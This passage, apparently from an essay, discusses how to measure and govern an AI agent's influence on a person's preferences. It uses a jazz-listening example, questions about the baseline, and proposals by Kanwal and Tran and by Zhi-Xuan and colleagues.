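Here d measures distance. Suppose Ben's liking for jazz would have risen from 50 to 54, 58 and 62 over the year if he had browsed, but stays at 50 with the agent. The gaps are 0, 4, 8 and 12, which total 24. The measure can therefore count a taste that never formed, as well as one that an AI pushed on someone, so it is well suited to the worry about delegation.

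But the total depends on the baseline. If Ben would otherwise have listened to a radio station that left his liking at 50, the same agent has an influence of zero. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies with context, and that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. The second limit doesn't settle the matter either, because it uses Ben's preferences at the end of the year, and if he is content with the agent's music by then, he has no complaint.

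*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* earlier proposed allowing only policies that look at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Doing nothing can also be harmful when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Few people want schools to stop deliberately shaping what children value.

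Kanwal and Tran concede that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further value judgments. Someone has to choose the baseline and the limits, and by default that would be the company that sells the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI plays, including assistant. AI may already have influenced those people's values, so negotiation doesn't fully solve the problem. They could still agree on rules that anyone can check, such as requiring a shopping agent to show its second choice and the difference in price, without first agreeing on how much Ben ought to like jazz.
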